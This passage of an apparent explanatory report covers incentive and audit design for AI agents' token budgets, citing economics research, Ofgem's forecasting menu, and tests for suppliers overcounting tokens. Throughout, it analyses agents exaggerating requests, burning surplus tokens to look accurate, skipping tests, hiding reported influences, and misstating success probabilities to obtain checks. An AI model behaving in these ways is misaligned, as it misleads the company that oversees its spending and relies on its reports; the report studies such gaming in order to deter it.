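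|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 20 | 200 | 160 | 800 |
| 10 | 100 | 180 | 900 |

Auditing is worthwhile if more than a sixth of the agents have a low need under the larger penalty, or more than half under the smaller one. When few agents have any reason to exaggerate, the company spends most of its audit budget on honest requests and would do better to grant every agent 40,000.

When audits work, they find no exaggeration, because agents that expect them ask honestly. The company may then be tempted to stop auditing, but the agents would start exaggerating again once they learned that it had stopped.

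An audit budget large enough to deter exaggeration when other agents are honest may be too small when many exaggerate. In the first row of the table, with a penalty of 90, five audits cover 10% of the 50 honest requests for 40,000. But if all 100 agents ask for 40,000, five audits cover only 5%, so each agent gains by exaggerating too. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) worked out the budget above which the company can prevent this, which is ten audits in this example. Universal exaggeration is an equilibrium under any rule if the company has ten audits or fewer, but with more it can eliminate that equilibrium by committing in advance to a rule that responds to the mix of requests it receives. It would normally need only about five of those audits and would hold the rest in reserve.

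Auditing slightly too little can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. In one example from Das and colleagues, honesty requires an audit rate of 25%. Just below that rate, every agent overclaims and the payoff is at most 0.25, while just above it every agent is honest and the payoff is nearly 1.88. A company that isn't sure how much its agents gain from exaggerating should therefore audit at somewhat more than the rate the formula gives.

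### What an AI agent can lose

A large penalty saves money on audits, but only if it affects the agent's behaviour. A company that trains its own agent can deduct as much as it likes from the training score. With a deduction of 990 and a gain of 10, auditing 1% of requests would be enough in theory, but only one in a hundred inflated requests would lead to a deduction, so the agent might learn slowly or not at all.

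After training, the company has less to threaten agents with, because smaller later budgets and warnings in the instructions affect only some of them, as described earlier. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* concluded that economic theory's guarantees hold for language models only when their behaviour follows the incentives.

A contract can impose a financial penalty on an outside supplier whose agent exaggerates its needs, which gives the supplier a reason to retrain or reconfigure the agent. This is probably the most dependable penalty after deployment, although it affects the agent only through the supplier.

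If the available penalty is small, the company can reduce the gain instead. With a penalty of 10, cutting an agent's maximum surplus per request from 10 to 2 lowers the required audit rate from 50% to 17%. If the company can't reduce the gain either, it has to check nearly every request that could be inflated, and it can save money only by carefully choosing which requests those are.

### A standard grant with checks above it

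Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered two parties who share the returns of a risky project. Only one sees the result, and proving it to the other is expensive. If they must decide in advance which reports always lead to a check, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed amount when the project does well and faces an audit only after reporting that it did badly.

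The payment has to be fixed when there is no audit. If it varied with the borrower's report, the borrower would always report whichever result led to the smallest payment. Insurance with a deductible works similarly, because customers don't claim for losses below the deductible, so the insurer doesn't have to check them.

For tokens, the equivalent is to let any agent have a standard grant without a check, and to check every request for more. Suppose needs are spread evenly from 0 to 120,000 tokens, each check uses 40,000 tokens and reveals the need exactly, and unused tokens are lost.

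| Rule | Average cost per job, in wasted tokens and checks |
|---|---|
| Grant everyone 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Check everyone | 40,000 |
| Grant 40,000 without a check, and check larger requests | 33,300 |

When needs are evenly spread, the best standard grant equals the cost of a check. If a check cost only 10,000 tokens, the company should grant 10,000 freely and check any request above that. An agent has no reason to lie under this rule. If the standard grant is 40,000, an agent that needs 30,000 does better taking it than facing a check that would reveal its need, and one that needs 50,000 does better with the check.

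Townsend also showed that checking only a random share of the reports in question can work better than checking all of them, and called this "a major criticism" of the simpler scheme. The formula *g*/(*g* + *P*) implies that this share can fall almost to zero if penalties are severe enough. If the agent can bear only a small penalty, the company has to check a much larger share, which brings it much closer to the simpler scheme.

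### Favouring one claimant by default

Often several agents want the same block of tokens, and the company wants to give it to the one that will use it best. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, found the best rule for this problem when there are no payments and an agent caught lying loses only the tokens it asked for. The company picks a favoured agent and sets a threshold. If no other agent makes a claim above the threshold, the favoured agent gets the tokens and the company checks nobody. Otherwise, the company checks the agent that made the highest claim, and that agent gets the tokens if the claim is true.

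Suppose two agents each have a repair whose value to the company is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. If the company makes agent A the favourite, its best threshold is a claim of 40 from agent B. At that claim, giving A the tokens unchecked is worth 50 on average. Checking and then choosing the better repair is worth 58 on average, minus 8 for the check, which is also 50.

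| Rule | Average value to the company, after checking costs |
|---|---|
| Choose at random, never check | 50.0 |
| Always check the higher claim | 58.7 |
| Favour A unless B claims more than 40 | 60.8 |
| Know both values at no cost | 66.7 |

Neither agent can gain by lying. When B claims 40 or less, A wins whatever it says. When B claims more, the company checks the winning claim, so a false one fails. The rule saves money because it skips the check in the 40% of cases where B's repair is worth 40 or less. In some of those cases A's repair is worth even less, and the company accepts the loss from choosing it.

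A higher checking cost raises the threshold. In this example, the company should stop checking altogether once a check costs 50.

Ben-Porath and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, the agent to favour is the one that is most expensive to check, has the most valuable jobs on average, or has jobs whose value varies least. A company might therefore favour an agent that does routine maintenance of known value, and make agents with speculative projects prove their claims. The favoured agent may still win rarely. In one of the paper's examples, it wins only slightly more than 1% of the time, because its rival is very cheap to check and nearly always passes the threshold.

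The rule depends on taking back the whole prize from an agent that lied. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, studied the case where the principal discovers the truth at no cost, but only after the winner has used part of the prize. If the company can take back only 40% of the tokens, a winner that lied still gets 60% of the benefit, so agents with poor projects will lie unless an honest claim gives them at least 60% of the best claimant's chance of winning.

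When there are many agents, the best rule is for the company to shortlist every agent that claims to be above a threshold, plus some of those that admit to being below it (60% in this example), and then draw a winner from the shortlist at random. If half of the agents are above the threshold, the winner is one of them 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% in a lottery among all the agents. Even free and perfect checks add little when the penalty is small and comes late.

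### Used, needed and explained

These models assume that a check reveals the truth. For a token request, the company could check how many tokens the agent used, how many it needed, and whether the reasons it gave were true.

Use is the easiest to check because a meter records it, but an agent can make an inflated request look accurate by spending the surplus. If it needs 20,000 tokens, asks for 40,000 and uses 39,000, its request looks 98% accurate. Another agent with the same need asks for 25,000 to be safe and uses 20,000, so its request looks only 80% accurate. A company that penalised unused tokens would punish the more honest agent and give both agents a reason to use up whatever they receive, leaving fewer tokens for other jobs.

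*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, recommends a matched check to find out whether extra computing made an answer more correct or only made the run longer. It cites work on web-browsing agents in which agents with added memory and skill modules rarely beat a plain agent that had the same number of tokens.

The company could make a similar comparison by running copies of the agent on the same repair, some with 20,000 tokens and some with 40,000. If both groups succeed equally often, the agent didn't need the larger grant. If the larger grant raises the success rate from 70% to 90%, whether the agent needed it depends on how much the company values the improvement. A request is therefore easier to check if it includes a target success rate.

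### A second run or an outside estimate

A second run gives the company evidence of how much the repair requires, independent of how much the first agent used. The second agent should start from the same files, work without seeing the first request and stop as soon as the repair passes its tests.

An outside estimate is cheaper, and can be based on how long a skilled person would take. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares this time with the fewest tokens any tested model needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The minimum rose with the human time, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2.

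Suppose a company knows from its records that repairs taking an engineer half an hour usually need 20,000 tokens. A one-hour repair should then need about 32,000 to 40,000. A request for 40,000 is reasonable for a one-hour repair but doubtful for a half-hour one, and the company can tell this without relying on anything the agent said.

The company should work from its own records. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these rise faster with task length than the exponent of its own trend implies. It describes the variation around the trend as significant and has tested the relationship only in software and cybersecurity. The fewest tokens any model used in a successful run is also a minimum that a particular agent may not be able to match.

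AISI's results suggest that checking a request with too small a budget can be misleading. About 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite were solved only when agents had at least 10 million tokens. For one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a second run fails under a tight limit, the company learns that the limit was too low for that run, and the original request may have been reasonable.

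Variation between runs limits what a single check can show. As described earlier, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically costs about twice as much as the cheapest. A company could try to distinguish a 20,000-token repair from a 40,000-token one by running it a second time and choosing the higher figure if that run uses more than about 28,000 tokens. If token use is lognormal with that much variation, the company would be wrong about 15% of the time in each direction. Averaging four extra runs would reduce the error rate to about 2% but cost four times as much.

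Errors like these change the required audit rate. If an audit catches only 85% of inflated requests, the required rate for a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90 rises from 10% to about 12%. More importantly, about 2% of the agents that honestly needed 40,000 tokens would lose half of them and pay the penalty of 90. Larger penalties reduce how often audits are needed but increase the harm from each mistaken accusation.

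An outside estimate is usually even less precise for a single job, but independent errors tend to cancel out over many jobs. If an agent's requests average twice the outside estimate over 50 jobs, while other agents' requests on similar jobs average about the same as the estimate, that agent deserves a closer look. The pattern wouldn't show that the agent was exaggerating, because it might honestly expect to use that much. To tell the difference, the company would need the fixed-grant comparison described earlier.

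### Checking the reasons

An agent might justify its request by saying that the repair affects six files and that three tests still fail. Checking such claims can take much less effort than repeating the work. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes that agents submit a short explanation with structured claims, such as numbers and yes-or-no statements, that software can partly check. A company could compare the number of files and failing tests with its own records in seconds. But true claims don't prove that the amount requested is right, because six files and three failing tests might justify 20,000 tokens as easily as 40,000.

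What agents report also depends on which claims the company checks. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models how much each part of their input had influenced an answer. To check a claim, they changed the relevant part of the input several times and recorded how often the answer changed. They could check only some of the claims, and scored each checked claim by how far it was from the measured result.

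Checking the parts that a model reports as most important gives it an incentive to report none. Suppose changing one part alters the answer half of the time. Three trials can only give a measured share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a model that truthfully reports 1/2 loses points whenever that part is checked. If it reports that nothing influenced its answer, it avoids the check and loses nothing. Adding a bonus for each reported influence that is checked creates the opposite incentive, to list parts that had no effect.

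The solution is to choose some checks without regard to the report. If the chance of a check doesn't depend on the report, the model does best by telling the truth. Zhang and colleagues also found that honesty is still better for the model than reporting nothing when the company directs most checks at the largest claims, as long as every claim has some chance of being checked. They tested five commercial models. When they spelled out the payoffs, changing the audit rule switched the models almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully.

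The same problem could affect token requests. In the rules above that check only large claims, the check is always right, so an honest agent has no reason to avoid it. If checks are sometimes wrong, an agent that needs 40,000 tokens may ask for 30,000, an amount small enough to go unchecked, and ask for more later. A company whose checks are unreliable should also check a few small requests.

### When the supplier keeps the meter

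So far, we have assumed that the company can at least trust the record of how many tokens an agent used. But when the company buys a model's output from a supplier, the supplier usually keeps that record and bills by it.

A model can divide the same text into more or fewer tokens, and the customer can't see which division it used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that charging per token therefore gives suppliers an incentive to report a higher count, which raises their revenue without changing the text or the cost of producing it. Competition may not remove this incentive, because customers compare advertised prices per token but can't check the counts. The paper doesn't show that any supplier has overreported.

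Removing the reward requires a price that depends only on the text. Velasco and colleagues proved that, among rules that add up a price for each token, only those that charge by the characters in the text meet this requirement. One such rule charges the same price for every character.

Suppose a supplier charges $10 per million tokens and its text averages four characters per token. An answer of 4,000 characters and 1,000 tokens costs one cent, but the supplier could raise the bill by 10% by reporting 1,100 tokens. If the supplier instead charged $2.50 per million characters, the answer would cost one cent whatever token count it reported, and the customer could count the characters.

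The supplier takes on some risk in return. Its costs still depend on the number of tokens, so it earns less on text with few characters per token, including many answers in languages other than English. Velasco and colleagues simulated per-character pricing for a small Llama model, setting the price to keep the average profit margin the same. When the original margin was 20%, the supplier still made a profit on 92.4% of answers.

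Charging by the character makes the bill match the text delivered, but it doesn't discourage unnecessary text, because a longer answer still earns the supplier more. The customer still has to find out whether the text was necessary. This way of charging also works only if the customer can see the text, and some suppliers hide the reasoning that a model does before it answers.

If the price stays per token, an independent auditor can check the counts. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for an auditor who can see the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token:

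1. The auditor sends the supplier a prompt and receives the text and its reported tokens.
2. It uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text.
3. It subtracts the estimate from the reported count. For an honest supplier, the difference averages zero.
4. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 1 plus a small weight times the difference.
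5. It repeats these steps with new prompts and flags the supplier if the score ever passes 20.

If the supplier is honest, the score's expected value stays at 1. Because the score also can't go below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every prompt and stop at any time, and the chance of a false accusation will still be at most 5%.

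If the supplier overstates its counts on average, the score tends to grow. With a weight of 0.07 and an overstatement of exactly two tokens per answer, the score would grow by 14% with each answer and pass 20 after 23 answers. Real differences vary, so detection usually takes longer. Velasco and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, the test will eventually catch any supplier that overstates the count on average, as long as its way of reporting stays the same.

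In simulations with small models from three families, the test caught misreporting suppliers after fewer than about 70 answers. It never flagged an honest supplier in 150 audits of each model. The researchers have not tried it on real suppliers. The test also requires access to the model, which is simple if anyone can download it, but a private model would require the supplier's cooperation or a legal requirement. An auditor can use past bills as well as new prompts, and so can still catch earlier overstatements by a supplier that becomes honest when the audit begins.

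A company can't easily use the same test on its agents' requests. The test works because the auditor can calculate what an honest count would be on average. The company has no such baseline for honest requests, since agents often misjudge their needs even when they have nothing to gain. If it scored requests against second runs in this way, it would eventually flag agents that honestly overestimate along with those that exaggerate.

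## Payment rules that reward an accurate request

A meter reading is much cheaper than an audit, but by itself it shows only what the agent used. A company can make the reading more useful by basing the agent's reward on both the reading and the request.

### A charge on the request and on the use

In 1971 Soviet planners began changing how they paid factory bonuses. Under the old scheme, planners set a target and paid a bonus for beating it, so managers understated what their factories could produce. Under the new scheme, planners proposed a target and the factory chose its own. A higher target raised the bonus, but missing it reduced the bonus by more than raising the target had added. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman worked out which target a manager would choose and pointed out that the scheme could also reveal a contractor's costs.

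For tokens, the company would set three prices:

- β for each unit the agent requests
- γ for each unit it uses beyond its request
- α, a refund, for each unit it requests but doesn't use

The refund must be the lowest of the three and the overrun price the highest. (γ is a price here, not the weight it stood for earlier.)

Suppose α, β and γ are 1, 2 and 5 points per thousand tokens, and the agent knows that its repair needs 20,000 tokens. It loses the fewest points by asking for exactly that amount. If it asks for 20,000, it loses 40 points. If it asks for 40,000, it loses 80 but gets 20 back for the tokens it doesn't use, so it loses 60 overall. If it asks for 10,000, it loses 20 plus 50 for the overrun, or 70 in total.

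Now suppose the agent is unsure of its need. Adding one unit to its request costs β. If the need exceeds the request, that unit saves γ. If not, the unit goes unused and brings back α. Let *F* be the chance that the request is enough. The agent should keep adding units until the cost equals the average return:

β = γ(1 − *F*) + α*F*, which gives *F* = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With prices of 1, 2 and 5, *F* is ¾, so the agent asks for the 75th percentile of its need. If the need is equally likely to be anything from 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, that is 40,000:

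| Request | Average payment in points |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 120 |
| 20,000 | 95 |
| 30,000 | 80 |
| 40,000 | 75 |
| 50,000 | 80 |

An agent that always knew how much it needed would pay 60 on average, so the rule also gives it a reason to look into a job before asking.

Under a flat charge per unit requested, the safety margin depends on the weight the agent gives to running out, which the company has to guess. If the company instead charges for tokens used beyond the request, it sets the price of running over itself. But the agent must be able to buy more tokens at that price, so the request can't also be a hard limit.

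Weitzman's advice on setting the prices also applies here. β should reflect the company's cost of setting a unit aside in advance, α the remaining value of a returned unit to the company, and γ the cost of finding a unit at short notice. Only their relative sizes affect the request. If β is halfway between the other two, the agent asks for the median. A risk-averse agent will ask for more than the formula gives.

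An agent can still use too many tokens or too few. The refund of 1 point per thousand tokens is its only reason to return them, so it will spend a spare thousand on anything worth more than that to it. It may also cut corners to avoid an overrun. Suppose the agent loses only 3 points by skipping tests, which saves a thousand tokens. It will skip them rather than lose 5 points for overrunning by a thousand, so 3 replaces 5 in the formula and the agent requests the median of its estimated use. It then never exceeds its request, but only because it skips tests on half of its jobs. Weitzman described the same effect in factories as an advantage, because managers who worked harder to reach their targets made output more predictable.

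### When saving now means less later

A company that doesn't want its agents to end up with negative scores could credit each job with 80 points, the amount it deducts for 40,000 tokens. Like the flat credit described earlier, this doesn't change the best request unless the company later adjusts the credit to match what the agent used.

Suppose an agent's jobs usually need 40,000 tokens, but one needs only 30,000. An honest agent spends 60 points on that job and keeps 20. If the company then cuts the credit to 60 points for the next five jobs, and each needs 40,000 tokens, the agent loses 20 points on each, or 100 in all. It would have done better to ask for 40,000 tokens on the easy job and use them all. Economists call this the *ratchet problem*.

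Soviet planners had long used each year's output to set the next year's target, a practice known as the ratchet. The reform was supposed to fix the numbers for five years at a time, which Weitzman expected to reduce the ratchet problem but not remove it. He also noted that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between factories. In university lecture slides, Grigoriadis blames the ratchet for the scheme's failure in practice.

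A commitment that the agent believes would solve the problem. The company could fix the credit for the next hundred jobs, however much the agent uses, or base it on what other agents use for similar jobs. With a fixed credit, if the work really gets easier, the company keeps paying too much until the hundred jobs are done.

The ratchet is more likely to affect a supplier, which can look years ahead, than an agent that starts afresh on each job.

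### How people respond in the laboratory

Accounting researchers have tried similar pay schemes on people. In one experiment, participants did a production task and helped set their own targets. The researchers measured *slack*, or how far a target fell below what the participant could be expected to produce. When superiors didn't know what participants could do, slack was significantly lower under a truth-inducing scheme than under one that rewarded easy targets. The difference between the schemes wasn't significant when superiors did know.

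Factors other than payment rules also affect slack. In one experiment, slack was about half as large when managers could reject workers' budgets as when workers set their own. People also tend to pad their budgets less than pure self-interest would predict, apparently because many dislike lying.

That dislike depends on the situation. An earlier experiment had found that when the superior could reject a budget, requiring a factual statement in the request made no difference to slack. Douthit and Stevens, in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, found a strong effect of honesty when subordinates didn't know how much their superior would earn. With less reason to think about whether the split was fair, subordinates seem to have paid more attention to telling the truth.

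An AI agent may have learned a similar habit of honesty in training, but a company can't assume so. The company can easily test whether agents answer differently when they have to state "this job will use 40,000 tokens" instead of just requesting 40,000.

### Ofgem's menu for network companies

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has tried a rule of this kind with billions of pounds at stake. Local electricity networks are monopolies, so Ofgem decides how much each may spend over several years. A company that spends less keeps part of the saving, which gives it a reason to forecast high costs.

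From the mid-2000s, Ofgem used an *information quality incentive* to counter this. It set each company's allowance by giving the company's forecast a weight of 25% and Ofgem's own estimate of efficient costs a weight of 75%. A higher forecast relative to Ofgem's estimate raised the allowance, but it also reduced the share of any saving that the company could keep, and it reduced an upfront reward or turned it into a penalty.

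*British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 ruling by the Competition and Markets Authority, shows how this worked for a company that expected to spend exactly what Ofgem estimated. All amounts are percentages of that estimate.

| Company's forecast | Gain without upfront payment | Upfront payment | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
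| 120 | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

The honest forecast pays the company best, but exaggerating by 10% costs it only 0.2% of its budget. Under the token charge above, an agent that knows it needs 40,000 tokens but asks for 44,000, also a 10% exaggeration, is charged 84 points instead of 80, which is 5% more.

In practice, forecasts stayed high. In the round the CMA examined, all five company groups under the menu forecast costs 4–13% above Ofgem's estimate. The gap could reflect honest disagreement, but Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reported that forecasts across several energy sectors had been systematically higher than what companies later expected to spend. Ofgem acknowledged that some of this difference could be real savings.

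The highest of the five forecasts came from UK Power Networks, which incurred an upfront penalty of about £32 million. Networks' *DNOs still able to 'game the system' under RIIO* reports that University of Exeter researchers projected the company would underspend by £929 million and profit by £496 million. The researchers took this as a sign that companies could still game the menu. The underspend doesn't prove that, because the company would have earned even more under the menu with an accurate forecast if Ofgem's estimate had stayed the same.

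However, Ofgem based its estimate partly on the companies' forecasts. Suppose a company expects to spend 100 but forecasts 110, which raises Ofgem's estimate from 100 to 105. Under the same menu, it gains about 4.6, compared with 1.7 for an honest forecast. A company can therefore gain more from even a small influence on the estimate than it loses through the penalty for exaggerating.

Ofgem (2019) named this as one reason for proposing to drop the menu. It also thought companies might give up some expected profit to reduce the risk of overspending, and that the rule was hard to explain inside a company. It had seen no evidence that companies paid their own forecasters for accuracy. Stronger penalties would have helped only a little. In the stronger versions Ofgem tested, a forecast 15% too high still cost only about 1% of spending.

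Ofgem also had trouble with commitment. In the round that went to the CMA, Ofgem cut its own cost estimates after companies had submitted their plans, and then made the upfront payments more generous. The increase in payments was worth about £290 million to the companies. It added the same percentage whatever a company had forecast, so it didn't make honest forecasts any less profitable, but it could lead companies to expect similar changes in future. The CMA accepted that Ofgem could make some adjustment, but partly upheld an appeal against this one. The decision reduced the companies' revenue by about £105 million, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*.

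Not everyone thought the menu had failed. Frontier Economics, in a report submitted to New Zealand's regulator, cited evidence that the menu had led companies to put more effort into accurate forecasts. Utility Week (2019) reported that one network company wanted Ofgem to improve the menu instead of abolishing it, while the consumer group Citizens Advice supported its removal.

As a replacement, Ofgem proposed letting companies keep more of their savings where it could estimate costs independently. For example, if it can do so for 60% of a company's spending, and lets the company keep half the savings on that part and none on the rest, the company keeps 30% overall. A company with AI agents could similarly reward savings on routine repairs, for which it has good records from other agents, but not on unfamiliar jobs, where a saving may only mean that the first request was too high.

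### Scoring a stated probability

An agent that reports how likely it is to succeed needs a different rule. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster its best average score when it states the probability it believes. One example is the *Brier score*, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

Suppose an agent believes it has a 70% chance of finishing a repair. If it reports 70%, its penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when it succeeds and 0.7² = 0.49 when it fails, which averages 0.21. If it reports 90%, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.25. Reporting 50% also gives an average of 0.25. Any misstatement raises the average penalty by the square of the error, so the agent always gets the lowest average by reporting what it believes.

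Arghal and colleagues point to earlier research showing that this guarantee can fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision, or when the decision affects the outcome.

Suppose an agent gains 0.05 each time a person checks its work, and a check happens whenever the agent says its chance of success is below 75%. The company scores every forecast against what the agent would have achieved alone. An agent that believes its chance is 85% can say just under 75%, which adds 0.01 to its penalty but earns it the check, so it gains 0.04 overall. The agent gains by lying whenever its true belief is between 75% and about 97%. Making the score ten times larger shrinks that range to 75–82%, but no increase eliminates it. As in the selection rules described earlier, the company can eliminate it by deducting what a check is worth to the agent, if it knows the amount.

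The other problem is that if the person takes over the job, there is no outcome to score. If the company scores only the jobs that the agent does itself, an agent that believes its chance of success is 80% expects a penalty of 0.16 for going ahead and none for handing over, so it prefers to hand over even if help is worth nothing to it. The company can avoid this by picking some jobs at random, having the agent do them alone whatever it said, and scoring only those, though some of them will fail for lack of help.

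### Paying for results

A company could also do without requests. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a principal that pays the agent a share of the value of its output. The agent chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend, and pays for them itself. The principal sees only the quality of the result.

Quality rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off, like the value of a task in the conflict calculation earlier. Let *M* be the highest accuracy a model can reach, *k* the rate at which its accuracy rises and *c* its cost per token. If the agent's share is *s*, it keeps adding tokens until the next one would cost more than its share of the improvement:

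tokens = ln(*sMk*/*c*) / *k*

Some models also use a fixed number of tokens before they produce any correct answers, which adds to this total.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open models answering math questions. The table uses their figures for two Llama models, the larger of which costs four times as much per token. The last column shows the principal's share of the accuracy.

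| Agent's share | Model it chooses | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Left for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Smaller | 510 | 43% | 37 |
| Just under 37% | Smaller | 700 | 47% | 30 |
| Just over 37% | Larger | 590 | 70% | 45 |
| 100% | Larger | 800 | 78% | 0 |

The principal does best by paying just enough to make the agent switch models. When the agent switches, token use falls and accuracy jumps, so a principal that judged effort by token use would wrongly conclude that the agent was making less effort. A simple learning program in the agent's role learned to switch at a share of 41%, close to the predicted 37%.

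This contract gives the agent no reason to inflate a request, but it gives the agent a reason to skimp. The agent pays for every token and receives only part of the benefit, so it uses 590 when 800 would be best for both sides combined. An outside supplier could instead pay a fixed fee for the job and keep the whole value of the result, removing the reason to skimp, but few suppliers may be willing to take that risk. The contract also requires the company to measure quality, which is easier for a mathematics answer than for a repair to billing software.

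### Does the agent respond to the payment?

These rules all assume that the agent acts to improve its payment. In training, a payment is a change to the agent's score, like the deduction for large requests described earlier. It can work even if the agent doesn't understand the rule.

The incentive is weak near the best request. In the first example, asking for 42,000 tokens instead of 40,000 lowers the agent's average payment by only 0.2 points, while the payment typically varies by about 20 points from job to job. Training will therefore probably discourage very high and very low requests long before it teaches the agent to request the exact percentile.

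Once an agent is trained, a payment may be only a sentence in its instructions, unless the payment changes a later budget or reaches the supplier as money. To test how language models respond to such a sentence, Sreenivas and Larson told three open models to maximise profit, showed them the results of their last 20 decisions, and had them choose a model and a token budget under different shares. All three chose the more expensive model more often as their share rose, but they spent fewer tokens than the most profitable amount. Two of them also chose the expensive model too often when their share was low. A company could expect a payment described in the instructions to move requests in the right direction, but not to the percentile it calculated.

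An agent may also count a payment at less than its face value. If the payment is all it cares about, discounting the three prices equally changes nothing, because only their relative sizes matter. But suppose the agent can also use spare tokens for extra attempts, worth 0.5 points per thousand to it. With prices of 1, 2 and 5 and a need between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens, its behaviour changes like this:

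| How much of the payment the agent counts | Request | What it does with spare tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 40,000 | Returns them |
| 60% | 40,000 | Returns them |
| 40% | 42,000 | Spends them |
| 30% | 46,000 | Spends them |
| Less than 25% | As much as it can get | Spends them |

The rule works well as long as the agent counts at least half of the payment, and it stops working below a quarter. A company that suspects the agent is discounting the payment can raise all three prices together, but this won't help if the agent ignores them completely.

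Timing can cause the opposite error. Suppose the company charges for the request at once but settles refunds and overruns at the end of the job, and the agent counts later amounts at half their value. The refund and the overrun price then count as 0.5 and 2.5, and the formula gives the 25th percentile, or 20,000 tokens. The agent asks for too little and overruns on three-quarters of its jobs. The company can avoid this by settling everything at the end.

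The company can test whether the payment works by changing a price. If it raises β from 2 to 3, the formula gives the median, so requests in the example should fall from 40,000 to 30,000. This is a better test than counting overruns, because an honest agent that underestimates its token use will overrun too often whatever the prices are. If requests don't move when β changes, the agent isn't responding to the charge, and the company will have to control its spending another way.

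## Caps, staged budgets and separate approvers

Even if an agent ignores payments, the company decides how many tokens to release, when, and who can approve more. These controls work without charging the agent, but they lead the company to refuse some requests it would have granted if it had known what the agent needed.

### Refusing worthwhile requests

Suppose a finished repair is worth 50,000 tokens to the company. Some repairs need 20,000 tokens and others need 40,000, and only the agent knows which is which. Every repair is worth doing. As in the earlier pooling example, the company can either grant 40,000 to everyone, which wastes the surplus on small repairs, or cap grants at 20,000 and leave the larger repairs undone. For 100 repairs, in tokens:

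| Small repairs out of 100 | Value if the company knew every need | Lost to surplus if it grants 40,000 | Lost to refusals if it caps grants at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 million | 0.4 million | 0.8 million |
| 50 | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 0.5 million |
| 80 | 2.6 million | 1.6 million | 0.2 million |

The cap is better when more than a third of the repairs are small. Using the cap means turning down repairs that return 1.25 tokens of value per token spent, even though any return above 1 is worth having.

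Antle and Eppen (1985), in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, used this reasoning to explain why firms often require new projects to return more than the firm's cost of capital. Division managers know more than headquarters about what a project needs. In the model, the best policy usually leaves some managers with a surplus and denies others a project that would have paid for itself.

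The refusals can be drastic. In a teaching problem, Ohio State University's *Ralph's rationing and taxes* (2017), a project brings in 100 and costs 18, 40, 50 or 90, with probabilities of 25%, 5%, 10% and 60%. Headquarters never learns the cost, so it pays the same amount for every project it approves. Before tax, the results are:

| Amount headquarters pays | Projects that go ahead | Lost to surplus | Lost to refusals | Average profit |
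|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25% | 0 | 14 | 20.5 |
| 40 | 30% | 5.5 | 11 | 18 |
| 50 | 40% | 8.5 | 6 | 20 |
| 90 | 100% | 24.5 | 0 | 10 |

Headquarters does best by refusing three-quarters of the projects, even though all of them are profitable. But a looser cap of 50 is almost as good and lets far more projects go ahead, so a company that isn't sure how its costs are distributed might prefer it.

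A company also has to enforce its cap when an exception would benefit it. When an agent asks for 40,000 tokens, the company could gain 10,000 by making an exception, but if agents expect exceptions, they will all ask for 40,000. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment* points out that a firm needs something to stop it from expanding its investment later, and that a fixed budget helps because raising more money takes effort. A company could similarly fix its monthly token budget in advance and make exceptions difficult to approve.

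Surplus can be useful as an incentive. *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000) shows that the chance of a larger surplus can motivate a manager to search harder for a good project. Likewise, an outside supplier that keeps what it saves has a reason to look for a cheaper repair.

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, measured how hard caps affect coding agents. They had an open model repair small faulty programs, either with a high hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens or with a cap of roughly two attempts. The cap cut the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5% and the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179. Most of the saving probably came from failing runs, since a quarter of the runs with the high ceiling continued until they hit it. On another set of programs, success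 rose from 63% with a cap of one attempt to 82% with a cap of four.

### How audits loosen a cap

A company that can audit some requests doesn't need such a rigid cap. *The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) models a company where headquarters gives a manager a spending limit, and the manager can ask for more at the risk of an audit.

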